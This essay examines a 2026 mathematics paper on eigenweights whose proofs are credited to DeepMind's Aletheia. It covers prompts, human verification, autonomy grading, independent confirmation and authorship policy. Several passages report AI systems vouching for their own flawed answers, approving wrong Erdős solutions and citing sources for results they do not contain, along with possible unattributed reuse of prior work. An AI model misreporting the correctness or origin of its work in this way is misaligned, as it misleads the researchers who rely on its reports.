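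The card is a summary, however, written by the people whose claim it supports. "Query the computation of eigenweights" could stand for one sentence or several pages of mathematics. Feng and colleagues suggest that when AI input is essential to a paper, its authors should publish at least the most important prompts and outputs. They posted theirs on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents. The exact wording there is better evidence than the card of how much guidance Aletheia received.

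The type A prompt almost certainly defined eigenweights, because the paper that introduced them was probably not yet public and Aletheia couldn't have looked them up. It also had to specify η, since the answer depends on it. It may well have included the known formulas for one and two ones, which would have helped Aletheia test its own formula but don't suggest using characters of symmetric groups.

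A hint about the method is less likely, because Feng, Yun and Zhang didn't know the field it came from. Deep Think failed on the same prompts, which also suggests that the prompts didn't make the solution obvious. The most likely guidance is therefore a precise statement of the problem in terms of polynomials. That would be a real help, but any mathematician would expect the same from a colleague who asked for a proof.

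The card introduces the second and third questions with "Proceed to query", which could mean that all three were part of one conversation. If so, Aletheia could use its type A proof when it started on type C, and the move to a new question implied that the earlier answer was acceptable. That implied approval would have been the only help that didn't come from Aletheia's own work.

### Checking the proofs

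People gave the verdict "fully correct", but DeepMind's documents give little detail about how they reached it. The documents give more detail about other trials. In the Erdős trial, Aletheia ran from 2 to 9 December 2025, and a team of mathematicians then narrowed down its answers. Most were not experts on the problems they were reading, and they worked fast, which may have made them less accurate. By about 21 December they had a small enough set for specialists to check carefully. The specialists consulted outside experts when an answer was correct but might not be new. For First Proof, DeepMind published the number of experts who accepted each answer, such as five out of seven for Problem 8.

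For the eigenweights, there is only Feng's own statement that the output was correct and the raw text for readers to check. The paper thanks Yun and Zhang for the collaboration that led to the problem but doesn't say that they checked the solution.

Human checking added no theorems, but it was essential because Aletheia had approved many flawed answers in the Erdős trial. Until someone had read the proof or tested the formula, the result was promising but unconfirmed.

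### Who wrote the paper

Aletheia supplied the theorems and proofs, and Feng wrote the text. The Decoder reported in *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* that Aletheia "independently wrote a math paper", an easy mistake that DeepMind's phrase about human intervention encourages. Feng and colleagues explain that people wrote the final papers because they believe only humans should be authors, and they don't suggest that the outputs were unreadable.

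Feng modestly describes this work as writing an Introduction and having "to fiddle with the exposition". The Introduction takes up more than four of the paper's 21 pages and will be the most useful part for many readers. It explains the volume formula, defines the eigenweights, compares the new results with the known ones and relates them to Shimura varieties.

The Introduction may also contain a little of Feng's own mathematics. In it, Feng uses Aletheia's two-by-two matrix for the even orthogonal groups to settle whether the operators always commute. Commuting operators do not come up in any of the queries on the card, so Feng may well have been the one to notice that the matrix settled the question, although Aletheia could have pointed it out in its answer. If Feng noticed it, the human contribution was slightly more than "expository".

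Rewriting can also introduce mistakes. In the January preprint, the theorem for type D has two question marks where it should refer to an earlier formula. This typesetting error is harmless, but a similar error in a sign or an exponent would have made a correct theorem false. Comparing the paper with the raw outputs therefore helps check Feng's work as well as Aletheia's.

### The three levels of autonomy

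DeepMind's team grades AI-assisted mathematics on two scales, autonomy and significance. They modelled the idea on the Society of Automotive Engineers' (SAE) levels for self-driving vehicles. The autonomy scale has three levels.

| Level | Definition | DeepMind's examples |
|---|---|---|
| H, primarily human | People produce the core mathematics. AI contributes at most minor parts, such as literature searches or routine proofs. | Arithmetic volumes; bounds for Markov decision processes |
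| C, human–AI collaboration | People and AI both contribute in an essential way. | Independent sets; generalization of Erdős problem 1051 |
| A, essentially autonomous | AI produces all the core mathematics without essential human intervention. | Eigenweights; individual Erdős problems |

DeepMind argues that the eigenweights paper qualifies for Level A because people supplied only the questions and the exposition. If the card is accurate, the paper clearly meets the definition. It fits the definition better than the Erdős solutions, which also received an A although people had to correct minor inaccuracies in some of them.

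The scale covers only what happens between the question and the proof. Suppose a conversation with an AI leads a mathematician to a key idea, but the AI contributes no mathematics. Feng and colleagues would grade this as Level H, even if the research might never have happened without the AI. The scale therefore credits neither an AI for inspiring a result nor a human for asking the question. This is consistent, but it leaves out much of what mathematicians do.

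### Objections to the grade

One objection is that posing a well-formed question is part of research, and often a hard part. Here it took three specialists and a long paper. The usual reply is that mathematicians credit a theorem to the person who proves it. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody regards Fermat as a co-author. Similarly, a doctoral student who solves a problem suggested by a supervisor often publishes alone.

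This reply justifies calling the proof autonomous, but it is less convincing for research as a whole. A student who depends on a supervisor for every problem is not yet an independent researcher, however good their proofs are. Aletheia was in that position here, since it didn't decide that eigenweights were worth computing, and people had already put the question in a form it could work on.

The grade also depends on how the work is divided into projects. Feng and colleagues put the arithmetic volumes paper at Level H and its sequel on eigenweights at Level A. Together they contain a human definition, a human volume formula, special cases from both people and AI, and an AI solution of the general case. Graded as a single project, they would probably be at Level C. The grades for Erdős problem 1051 are also split, with an A for Aletheia's solution and a C for the paper that generalizes it.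 Grading the papers separately is reasonable because they answer different questions, but an A for a sequel shouldn't obscure how much human thought went into the original.

After type A, an expert chose to ask about types C and D, and left out type B and the exceptional groups. These choices required little judgement, because they followed the list of cases that Feng, Yun and Zhang had left for the sequel. Anyone with that list and the definitions could have sent the same queries in the same order, whatever Aletheia had answered before. The expert's choice of questions is therefore a much weaker objection here than for the generalization of problem 1051, where people built on what the AI had just proposed.

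Another problem is that Feng helped to grade a paper with Feng as its only author. The team consulted eleven mathematicians who did not co-write the report, one of them affiliated with DeepMind, but the discussions covered the mathematical community's worries about AI in general. Feng and colleagues don't say that the eleven assessed individual papers. In the team's defence, it made the evidence public, so anyone can propose a different grade. It also showed some restraint by putting two papers with non-trivial AI contributions at Level H, on the grounds that the human authors could have supplied those parts themselves. This makes deliberate inflation less likely, but an independent grade would still be worth more. Feng and colleagues write that any common standard has to come from the mathematical community.

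### The attempts that failed

The eigenweights paper was one of three that came from what Feng and colleagues call "spontaneous positive outcomes" in DeepMind's wider testing. The systems made no progress on most problems in that testing by themselves. The team doesn't give the total number of problems, so readers can't work out a success rate or judge whether Aletheia was just lucky with the question.

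The Erdős trial does have a known total.

| Stage of the Erdős trial | Number | Share of all problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 | 100% |
| Answers returned as potentially correct | 212 | 30.3% |
| Answers that people could grade | 200 | 28.6% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| Correct for the problem as intended | 13 | 1.9% |
| New, for all or part of the problem | 4 | 0.6% |
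| Enough for a research paper on its own | 0 | 0% |

DeepMind counted 13 of the 200 gradable answers (6.5%) as meaningfully correct. Nine of those 13 were not new. In five cases, Aletheia found an already published solution. In the other four, it produced its own argument, and people later found an earlier solution in the literature. One of these problems was answered in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had posed it.

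These rates don't apply directly to the eigenweights, which were probably an easier target, but the trial shows roughly how much human work an autonomous result can require. Aletheia reduced that work considerably by returning no answer to 488 of the problems. It still returned about 16 answers for every one that was meaningfully correct, and 53 for every one that was new. Mathematicians had to sort through them, then search the literature for earlier solutions.

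Selection changes the meaning of "autonomous", but it does not make the eigenweights proof less correct or suggest that anyone helped Aletheia find it. The card shows one answer to each query, so the selection seems to have been between problems and not between many attempts at the same one. An SAE level describes what a vehicle's driving system is designed to do whenever it is in use under suitable conditions. People would not call a car self-driving if it reached its destination on only two trips out of a hundred, even if it had no help on those two. DeepMind's levels, however, describe individual results, which people grade after they know the attempt succeeded.

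Level A means that Aletheia found this particular proof by itself, not that mathematicians could trust the results of research it does unsupervised. DeepMind's heading for the paper, "Reliable autonomous research", is an overstatement, and Feng and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that AI can consistently solve research-level problems.

First Proof came closer to testing autonomy in the stronger sense, because mathematicians with no connection to AI companies chose the problems. DeepMind's team pasted in the problem statements unchanged, used a prompt fixed in advance to check and extract the answers, and reported the failures. According to the majority of experts on each problem, one run of Aletheia solved four of the ten and the other solved five. Feng and colleagues consider only the solution to Problem 7 publication grade, and three mathematicians had already solved that problem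 but had not yet published their proof.

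## How mathematicians have judged the result

Published judgements of the eigenweights paper come mostly from Feng and DeepMind, from two students of Yun and Feng who solved a more general problem soon afterwards, and from one mathematician's history of the field. They are much stronger evidence that the result is correct than that it is important.

### Checks on the proof

The only check before release that anyone has described is Feng's own. In the Aletheia report, Feng and colleagues thank 26 experts, including Yun and Zhang, for "mathematical discussions on the work". But that work includes several papers and 700 Erdős problems, and they don't specify who discussed what. Yun and Zhang had good reason to read a formula that completes their own theorem, so they may well have checked it, but neither has said so in print.

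Neither Feng's declaration of AI usage nor the Aletheia report mentions a machine-checked version of the proof. The proof for GLₙ looks like a reasonable candidate for one, because it deals only with polynomials and diagrams after the localization step. Someone would still have to confirm that the formal definition of an eigenweight matched the one Feng, Yun and Zhang intended. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, stresses this step. It would be fairly easy here, since the definition takes only about a page.

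A weaker check has also become available since February. Liu describes OSVerify, a program that uses one AI agent to flag possible errors in a proof written in ordinary language and another to test whether they are real. It found an error that three other AI systems had missed over twelve rounds of review of a number theory manuscript. Anyone could run such a program on the raw outputs that DeepMind posted.

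### A second route to the same numbers

The best evidence for the formulas came in April 2026, when Zeyu Wang and Wenqing Wei posted their paper on the arithmetic volume of shtukas. They computed eigenweights by a different method, which doesn't use characters of symmetric groups, and gave a new proof of the volume formula. They invite readers to compare their formulas with each of Feng's three theorems, and they list the values for all classical groups of rank up to 4.

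Their list includes 4, 2, 4 for PGL₄ with two ones and 4, 4, 4, 2 for the standard coweight of PSO₈. Both agree with the values found earlier, but neither is a strong test of Aletheia's new theorems, because Feng, Yun and Zhang already had formulas for these cases. The spin coweights of PSO₈ are new, but they must also give 4, 4, 4, 2 because of the group's threefold symmetry.

The spin coweights of the symplectic groups are a better test, since nobody had a general formula for them before Aletheia. For type A, the first case beyond the published list is GL₆ with three ones, but Wang and Wei's general formula covers it and takes only a short calculation.

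| Group and coweight | Feng's formula | Wang and Wei | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGL₆, three ones | −198, −54, −98, −110, −170 | 198, 54, 98, 110, 170 | −1 |
| PSp₆, spin | 1/2, 5/16, 1/2 | 64, 40, 64 | 2⁷ |
| PSp₈, spin | 44/16, 19/16, 28/16, 41/16 | 5632, 2432, 3584, 5248 | 2¹¹ |

The ratios come from different conventions. Wang and Wei choose signs that make the eigenweights positive. For the symplectic groups, they also start from a class that is twice Feng's, and each side then raises its class to the power N, which is 7 for PSp₆ and 11 for PSp₈. After adjusting for these differences, all twelve numbers agree.

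The two methods sum quite different quantities. For the last GL₆ value, Feng's formula combines the dimensions of three representations, 210 + 35 − 75, while Wang and Wei's adds signed multinomial coefficients, which group into 210 − 130 + 90. Both give 170. Two wrong formulas would be very unlikely to agree in every case, though only a proof can establish either formula for every n.

### A check on the Pfaffian

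Another paper written with AI provides a further check. In the revised version of their article, Wang and Wei cite separate "AI-assisted" work by Burak Aricioglu and Wang, *A closed formula for eigenweights*. This second paper gives a closed formula for the eigenweights of every coweight and proves an identity about their sum.

The identity involves a second constant, b, which appears in Wang and Wei's volume formula unless the curve has genus 1. Aricioglu and Wang prove that b is half the sum of the eigenweights. For minuscule coweights, Wang and Wei show that b is also half the product of three easily computed numbers. The sum of the eigenweights is therefore

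(squared length of the coweight) · N · (degree of the flag variety).

The degree is the integral of the top power of the natural class on the flag variety. For a quadric it is 2.

This identity tests a part of Feng's paper that the table does not cover. For the spin coweight of PSO₁₀, the squared length is 5 · (1/2)² = 5/4, N is 11 and the degree is 12, so the eigenweights should add up to 165. Feng's formulas give 44, 19, 28 and 41 for the power sums and 33 for the Pfaffian, which add up to 165. Aletheia's proof needed a separate argument for the Pfaffian, so a mistake there could easily have left the other four values unaffected.

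The identity also holds for the GL₆ example, where the five absolute values sum to 3/2 · 10 · 42 = 630.

### What was new

Feng's paper settled three things that Feng, Yun and Zhang had left open: the coweights of GLₙ with three or more ones, the spin coweights, and whether the operators always commute. All three answers appear to be new. Wang and Wei treat Feng's paper as the first source, describing their own formulas as more elementary than "those previously known", which are Feng's.

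Mathematicians were also working on the problem. When Feng, Yun and Zhang announce the eigenweights paper, they mention work in progress by Wang that would extend both the volume formula and the eigenweights to all coweights of all types. Wang and Wei write in their acknowledgements that Yun introduced Wang to the problem and Feng introduced Wei to it. Without Aletheia, mathematicians would probably have had the missing values by the spring of 2026, but they might not have found the link with symmetric groups, which Wang and Wei's method doesn't need.

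Another doubt about novelty is "subconscious plagiarism," which DeepMind's team warns of in discussing four Erdős problems for which Aletheia's solution turned out to have a published predecessor. The team searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to make sure it had not copied those solutions directly, but they concede that it could still have absorbed them during training or through intermediate sources. They describe no such search for the eigenweights.

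The risk seems smaller here, because the question was almost certainly not public when Aletheia answered it. An earlier author would have had to compute the same integrals for some other reason. That could have happened for part of the argument, most likely the lemma that integrates a Schur polynomial by cutting a rectangle off its diagram. Feng found results similar to this lemma but no exact reference for it. If an exact source turned up, Aletheia would deserve less credit for the lemma, but the eigenweight formulas would still be new.

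### DeepMind's scale of significance

DeepMind's team rates the importance of a result separately from its autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Level | Name | Criterion | DeepMind's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty | Suitable for an olympiad or as an exercise for PhD students | Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 |
| 1 | Minor novelty | New, but below the standard of a professional research paper | Erdős problem 1051 |
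| 2 | Publication grade | Publishable in a peer-reviewed research journal in good standing | Eigenweights; arithmetic volumes; independent sets |
| 3 | Major advance | At the level of the five leading general journals | None of its own |
| 4 | Landmark breakthrough | Of importance and influence for a generation | None of its own; the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |

Journals aimed at students or devoted to exposition don't count for level 2. The eigenweights paper was only a candidate for this level in February, because no journal had yet accepted it.

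The team deliberately made level 2 wide enough to include most professional papers. Mathematicians broadly agree on which five journals are the best, but the team expected any finer ranking to start disputes about the worth of human research. The team says that its own five papers at this level are "very spread out in significance and difficulty", but doesn't rank them.

This is a sensible way to avoid insulting anyone, but it makes the rating uninformative. The rating only places the eigenweights paper above an exercise and below a major advance. The research group Epoch AI divides this range further when it rates the unsolved problems in one of its mathematics benchmarks, with "moderately interesting" below "solid result". The eigenweights problem would probably fall in one of those two categories, because three established mathematicians needed the answer for a long paper but few others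 did.

Feng and colleagues insist that only experts in the relevant area can assign a level. Very few people are experts on eigenweights, and most of the visible ones posed the question or are students of those who did.

### "Elegant" or "complicated"

The Aletheia report says the agent found "an elegant way" to calculate the eigenweights. Wang and Wei complain that even the type A formulas involve "complicated information such as the character tables of symmetric groups". That is a criticism of the answer, so it is compatible with the report's praise of the method. The proof for GLₙ needs only a few textbook tools, and it is not obvious beforehand that they fit together. But the resulting formula does not show why PGL₄ should have eigenweights 4, 2, 4.

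Wang and Wei's description does explain this. Every group G has a Langlands dual group, and each coweight of G corresponds to an irreducible representation of the dual. The dual of PGL₄ is SL₄, and the coweight (1, 1, 0, 0) corresponds to a six-dimensional representation of SL₄ whose basis is the pairs 12, 13, 14, 23, 24 and 34. Reversing a pair changes its sign, and a pair with a repeated index is zero.

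A particular matrix, e, lowers one index at a time by 1 and adds up the results. Four applications take the bottom pair to a multiple of the top one:

34 → 24 → 14 + 23 → 2 · 13 → 2 · 12.

To find an eigenweight, one interrupts this climb with a jump up and a matching jump down, then completes it. For the factor ζ(s + d), the jump covers d − 1 steps. The interruption can come at any of five places, including the start and the end, and the eigenweight is the total coefficient of 12 over the five interrupted climbs.

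- For ζ(s + 4), the jump covers three steps. It fits at 34 and at 24, and each contributes 2. Anywhere later it would go past the top. The eigenweight is 4.
- For ζ(s + 3), the jump covers two steps. At 34 it contributes 2. At 24 it produces the pair 22, which is zero, and at 14 + 23 it produces 12 + 21, which cancels. The eigenweight is 2.
- For ζ(s + 2), the jump covers one step, and the five contributions are 0.8, 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0. The eigenweight is 4.

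The middle value is smaller because a jump of two steps survives in only one place. The same method works for every group and coweight, whereas Feng's paper needs a separate theorem for each type. Wang and Wei believe theirs is the first formula for derivatives of L-functions in which the dual group plays a direct role. This would interest many more mathematicians than the eigenweights, because the dual group is central to the Langlands programme, a large set of conjectures linking number theory to representation theory.

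### What else Wang and Wei added

Wang and Wei's theorem covers all coweights. Most non-minuscule coweights bring singular points, so they replace ordinary cohomology with intersection cohomology, which is designed for singular spaces. They also give rules for computing the eigenweights of a sum of two coweights from data about each one, which reduces the work to finitely many basic coweights for each group. For SO₇ and the coweight (1, 1, 0), for example, the eigenweights are 384, 184 and 328.

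Wang and Wei also computed values for the exceptional groups, which Feng had left out. For the minuscule coweights of E₆, they are 408, 221, 216, 255, 299 and 369. For E₈, the smallest eigenweight they list is about 10¹⁵.

Apart from the even orthogonal groups of even rank, every eigenweight that Wang and Wei computed is a positive whole number. They say they have no conceptual explanation for this pattern, which would have been hard to notice from Feng's formulas. Those formulas give fractions for the symplectic groups, and they are sums with alternating signs, so it isn't clear in advance whether a value will be positive.

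Feng's formula is still useful for a single small case, but anyone developing the theory further will more likely start from Wang and Wei.

Wang and Wei's complaint about character tables carries some weight because they know the subject well. But Yun is Wang's adviser and Feng is Wei's, so it would be surprising if they had dismissed the paper. They were also presenting new formulas, which gave them a reason to stress the drawbacks of earlier ones. The complaint was at least a settled view, since it appears in the earlier version on Wang's website and they kept it in the revision. They thank an anonymous referee in the revision, but that referee was reviewing their paper, not Feng's.

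### Comment from further away

Few mathematicians outside this circle have published an assessment of the eigenweights paper. Some well-known mathematicians are named in related work, which could be mistaken for an endorsement of the result. The Aletheia report thanks Daniel Litt and Ravi Vakil for mathematical discussions and lists them among the mathematicians consulted about the community's concerns over AI, but it attributes no opinion of the eigenweights proof to either. Terence Tao is a senior author of the survey by Jiang and colleagues, which proposes general standards of evidence for AI-assisted mathematics.

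Jiang and colleagues' standards are still useful here. They want readers to judge separately whether the statement is the intended one, how far the proof has been verified, what the workflow was and how much computation it used, whether the records are public, what people contributed, and whether outsiders have judged the result original and important. The eigenweights paper does well on public records and on disclosing the human contribution. It does worst on outside review, and less well on reporting computation, because the only information in the Aletheia report is that Aletheia and Deep Think used comparable amounts in total.

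Liu's notes of November 2026 come closest to an independent placement of the paper. Liu lists Aletheia's work, including the eigenweights paper, under "Combinatorics and small research results", and begins a new heading, "Publishable and important results", with the unit-distance disproof of May 2026. The division seems to be mainly about importance, although the headings, read literally, would put the paper below DeepMind's level 2. Liu never says that the paper is unpublishable, and the first group also contains a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square array of 1s and −1s that had been the smallest unknown case since 2005.

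Liu isn't a complete outsider either. Liu thanks Wang for discussions, and Wang and Wei cite a 2025 paper on a related subject by Wang and a Shurui Liu, who is apparently the same Liu. Liu also warns that the notes are biased and represent only one person's perspective.

Among the people who contribute to the human understanding of an AI-assisted proof, Liu ranks those who explain the solution first, those who use the tools to obtain it second, and those who build the tools far below both. By that measure, Feng's Introduction and Wang and Wei's account of the dual group matter more than Aletheia's original output. Many mathematicians would probably agree, at least for a result whose main use is to support a larger theory.

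### Against the AI results of later 2026

In February, Feng and colleagues wrote that autonomous results were still brief and elementary compared with typical human papers. They attributed the successes more to clever technical manipulation or wide knowledge of the literature than to what mathematicians would call creativity. The eigenweights proof fits this description quite well, since it applies standard tools from one field to a question from another. Feng and colleagues also wrote that no autonomous result had come close to the standard of the five leading journals.

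That last statement was out of date within about three months. Erdős had conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved this with a construction from algebraic number theory, and nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. According to Liu, many mathematicians consider the disproof worthy of a journal such as the *Annals of Mathematics* because its method was so new. That would make it level 3 on DeepMind's scale.

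In August, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with Lean certificates. Some researchers in the field suspected that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work. Unattributed sources, which DeepMind had warned about, were now the subject of a public dispute. The Lean certificates couldn't settle it because they verify only that the proofs are correct.

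OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October is the closest parallel to the eigenweights paper, because OpenAI credited them to itself and named no human authors. They came from about 4,000 attempted problems. About half were unverified at release, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three and revised fourteen. Liu still thinks many would be publishable in top journals if correct. Feng's paper was much more modest, but a specialist had read and rewritten all of it before anyone else saw it.

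In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced by the same mathematician at Anthropic who had announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July. The proof was also found with Claude, and was released as a Lean formalization. DeepMind's team had suggested the proof of the Poincaré conjecture as an example of level 4, and the Riemann hypothesis has similar stature. Both results might count as collaborations on DeepMind's autonomy scale, because a person worked with Claude on each.

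Later results also attracted far more scrutiny. Within a day after the Jacobian counterexample was announced, others had verified it in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, and Tao wrote an explanation of it. Far fewer people had a reason to study the eigenweights. Wang and Wei, who published formulas that readers can compare with Feng's, had learned of the problem from their advisers.

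## Authorship and publication

As far as is publicly known, the eigenweights paper is still a preprint, so DeepMind's claim that it is good enough for a journal rests mainly on DeepMind's own judgement.

### Submitted, with no acceptance announced

In a note to their table of results, Feng and colleagues write that the works they rate as publication grade "have been submitted for publications", but they don't name the journals. By early December 2026, ten months after Feng posted the paper, no journal had announced plans to publish it.

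The silence is weak evidence either way, because peer review is slow and journals don't announce rejections. The paper may still be with its first referee, or one journal may have rejected it and Feng may have submitted it to another.

Acceptance by a journal would be good evidence that the theorems are new and worth a paper, but not that Aletheia can write one. The referee is judging Feng's text, including an Introduction that explains why the eigenweights are of interest. A journal could well accept the theorems in this form and reject Aletheia's raw output for lack of context.

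### Why Feng is the only author

A mathematician who signs a paper normally takes both credit for its ideas and responsibility for its mistakes. Aletheia found the proofs in the eigenweights paper, but it cannot take responsibility for any mistakes in them.

DeepMind's mathematicians hold that only people should sign research papers, even when an AI has contributed enough to earn a human co-authorship. This is because whoever signs is accountable for the whole paper, and in their view only a human can be. That accountability includes citing the right earlier work and describing it accurately, which no proof checker can guarantee. If someone found Aletheia's main lemma in an old paper, for example, a person would have to correct the record and explain the omission.

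The argument is sound about responsibility, but it doesn't settle who should get credit. A reader who sees only Feng's name will assume that Feng proved the theorems. Universities also hire and promote mathematicians partly on their lists of papers, so a misleading byline can affect those decisions.

Feng discloses the AI's role prominently, in both the abstract and the note below it, so nobody who opens the paper could reasonably be misled. But a bibliography entry doesn't include the abstract. DeepMind's own report cites the paper as "Feng26", and anyone who cites one of the paper's formulas will put Feng's name next to it.

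The byline also leaves out the other people who built Aletheia. Feng thanks one of them, Trieu Trinh, for technical help, and describes the work as a collaboration with the DeepMind team led by Thang Luong. Feng lists only a Berkeley address, so readers learn of the DeepMind connection from the note and the acknowledgements.

### arXiv and the publishers

Feng could not have listed Aletheia as an author on arXiv in any case, because arXiv doesn't allow AI tools as authors. It requires authors to report any significant use of text-generating AI, and it holds everyone who signs a paper responsible for all of its contents, however they were produced. DeepMind's principle requires little more than arXiv's rules do.

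arXiv's moderators look at whether a submission is on topic and of interest to scholars. They don't referee it, so the paper's presence on arXiv says almost nothing about whether the proofs are right.

In May 2026, arXiv announced an immediate one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" of careless AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Specialists in research integrity welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Such evidence could include references to papers that don't exist or a leftover AI-generated comment with instructions to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026).

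The eigenweights paper came out almost four months before this announcement, but the rule would not have put it at risk because an expert had rewritten the text. The rule is less useful against the subtler mistakes that Aletheia still makes, such as citing a real paper for a theorem it doesn't contain.

Commercial publishers have similar policies. Springer Nature and Elsevier, which both publish many mathematics journals, decided in 2023 that an AI tool can't be an author and that authors must disclose their use of one. They were thinking mainly of researchers who used a chatbot to help with the writing. For the eigenweights paper, the AI produced the theorems and a human wrote the prose, but both requirements still apply.

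### The Leiden Declaration

The most detailed statement from mathematicians is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published on 2 June. It grew out of a conference in Leiden in September 2025, attended by about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and fourteen other members of a working group drafted the declaration after the conference. It is not binding, but the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it and thousands of people have signed it.

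The working group asks mathematicians to include a section in their papers on the tools and computing resources they used, to take full responsibility for proofs and citations, and to make a real effort to find the sources behind an AI's result. If they can't establish the sources, they should say so in the paper. The group also wants professional societies to set standards for results that come from AI, which might include a human account of the central argument, a formal proof where appropriate, or an outside review before submission.

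The eigenweights paper already did much of this four months before the Declaration. Feng disclosed the tool, took responsibility, wrote a human account of the argument and linked to the raw outputs. The paper has no formal proof, and its declaration of AI usage gives no figure for the computation Aletheia used. DeepMind also publicized the result before any journal had reviewed it. The working group especially criticizes companies that announce results in a press release or blog post without a research paper, but anyone could read this paper before the announcement.

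The disagreement about credit is sharper. The working group writes that both credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". Feng kept the responsibility but gave Aletheia the credit. The Declaration's reasoning is that AI can hide the human labour behind a result but doesn't replace it. Aletheia's proof does depend on human work, from Frobenius's identity to the localization formula. But so does every human proof, and we still credit the person who saw how to combine the pieces. If Feng had strictly followed the Declaration on credit, readers would have had a less accurate idea of where the proof came from.

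### Gowers's doubts

Timothy Gowers raises a similar problem in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* (2026). Gowers, a Fields medallist, attended the Leiden conference but chose not to sign the Declaration, mostly because of uncertainty about some of its recommendations. Gowers is glad the Declaration exists and agrees with its advice to individual mathematicians, except for the recommendation to "affirm the humanity of authorship". Gowers's example is OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture. People explained the proof very well, and the model used difficult mathematics that people had created, but nobody has credited the solution itself to a human, and Gowers thinks nobody should.

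Gowers then imagines an AI that reads the literature, solves the problems it finds there and formalizes its own solutions. No human would have anything to take credit or responsibility for. Gowers wonders whether that would be so bad, and points out that astronomers study stars that aren't named after anyone without any trouble.

The eigenweights proof has no formal version, so someone had to read it and vouch for it, and DeepMind's argument from responsibility still applies. The argument would be weaker for a result with a complete Lean proof, though someone would still have to check that the formal statement was the right one and that the citations were fair.

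Gowers also expects that if, in future, one person gets an AI to solve an important problem with a single prompt and another works through the solution and explains it to everyone else, we will want the second person to get most of the credit. Feng did both, and on this view deserves the byline much more for the 21 pages of explanation than for the three prompts.

The Declaration calls for results to keep appearing in peer-reviewed venues, but Gowers thinks journals now add only a little prestige to papers that people already read on arXiv, and would see it as a benefit if a large number of AI-assisted papers made the present system unsustainable.

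The history of the eigenweights paper fits this account of how mathematics spreads. By April, Wang and Wei had responded to it with formulas of their own, without waiting for a journal. But they knew about the problem from their advisers, who had helped to pose it. A referee with no such connection would give the paper an independent assessment, which it is not publicly known to have had, so peer review seems more valuable here than Gowers's general view suggests.

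### What a referee would ask

An editor may struggle to find that referee, since most of the visible experts on eigenweights have ties to Feng. The editor could split the job between two people. The proof for GLₙ does not use shtukas, so a specialist in combinatorics could check most of it. An arithmetic geometer could then judge whether the answer matters.

To judge correctness, the referee has to read the printed proof. The prompts and raw outputs could show whether a mistake was Aletheia's or was introduced in the rewriting, but they don't make any step more valid. Running the four-step recipe on a few small cases and comparing the results with the formulas would be more useful. The referee can now also use Wang and Wei's values, which didn't exist when Feng and colleagues reported the submission. It would be sensible to look up each theorem the proof relies on, because Aletheia sometimes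 misstates what a source proves.

The prompts are more useful for deciding who found the proof, because they show whether a person suggested characters of symmetric groups or supplied a target formula. They don't show whether the result is new, since Aletheia could have found the argument without Feng's help and still have reproduced something from its training data. The outputs list the works Aletheia chose to cite, which may not include everything that influenced it, so the referee would have to search the literature, as for any other paper. The obvious place to start is the lemma about cutting a rectangle off a diagram, because Feng reports finding no exact reference for it. The Leiden Declaration calls for this kind of admission.

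The hardest thing for a referee to decide is probably whether the result is interesting enough to publish, and the prompts don't help with that. Feng left out the exceptional groups because a finite calculation handles them, and a sceptical referee could object that the same is true of any particular classical group, so a formula isn't needed. Two reasonable answers are that a formula covers infinitely many groups at once, and that the calculation for even orthogonal groups shows that an assumption in the main theorem of Feng, Yun and Zhang can fail. A referee reporting now would probably also ask for a comparison with the more general formulas of Wang and Wei.

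An editor might also be tempted to publish the paper because an AI produced it. The Leiden working group worries that institutions will start to reward the use of AI for its own sake in this way. Editors can guard against this by asking whether the same theorems would deserve publication if Feng had proved them by hand.

The referee can ignore the raw outputs when judging the exposition, because the journal's readers will see only Feng's text. The referee could ask for ordinary improvements, such as a clearer account of what the three integration lemmas have in common. Feng's second version no longer has the broken cross-reference in the type D theorem.

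The published prompts matter mostly for checking the note that credits Aletheia. An editor should still care about them, because a false note would mislead readers about the paper's origin even if every theorem were correct.

### One paper or 722

OpenAI took a different approach on 6 October 2026, when it put 722 manuscripts on GitHub with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them on 7 October because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on the same construction. OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn manuscript and revised fourteen others, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements.

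Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that it wasn't surprising that one error had led to the withdrawal of three papers, and he suspected that readers would find more errors. Liu reports that the checking program OSVerify has since found mistakes in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the 722 papers, but this isn't an error rate, because nobody could have read all of them in a day.

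An error is less likely to spread this way in the eigenweights paper. Each of its three proofs has its own integration lemma, so a wrong sign in one lemma needn't affect the other two proofs.

OpenAI's release was better documented than DeepMind's in one respect, because it included the total number of problems attempted. DeepMind has never published the corresponding number for the testing that led to the eigenweights paper.

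But Liu says that about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. Anyone who wants to rely on one of these has to do the work that Feng did before posting the eigenweights paper, possibly without Feng's knowledge of the problem. Even for the verified manuscripts, someone has to trace the sources and explain the idea.

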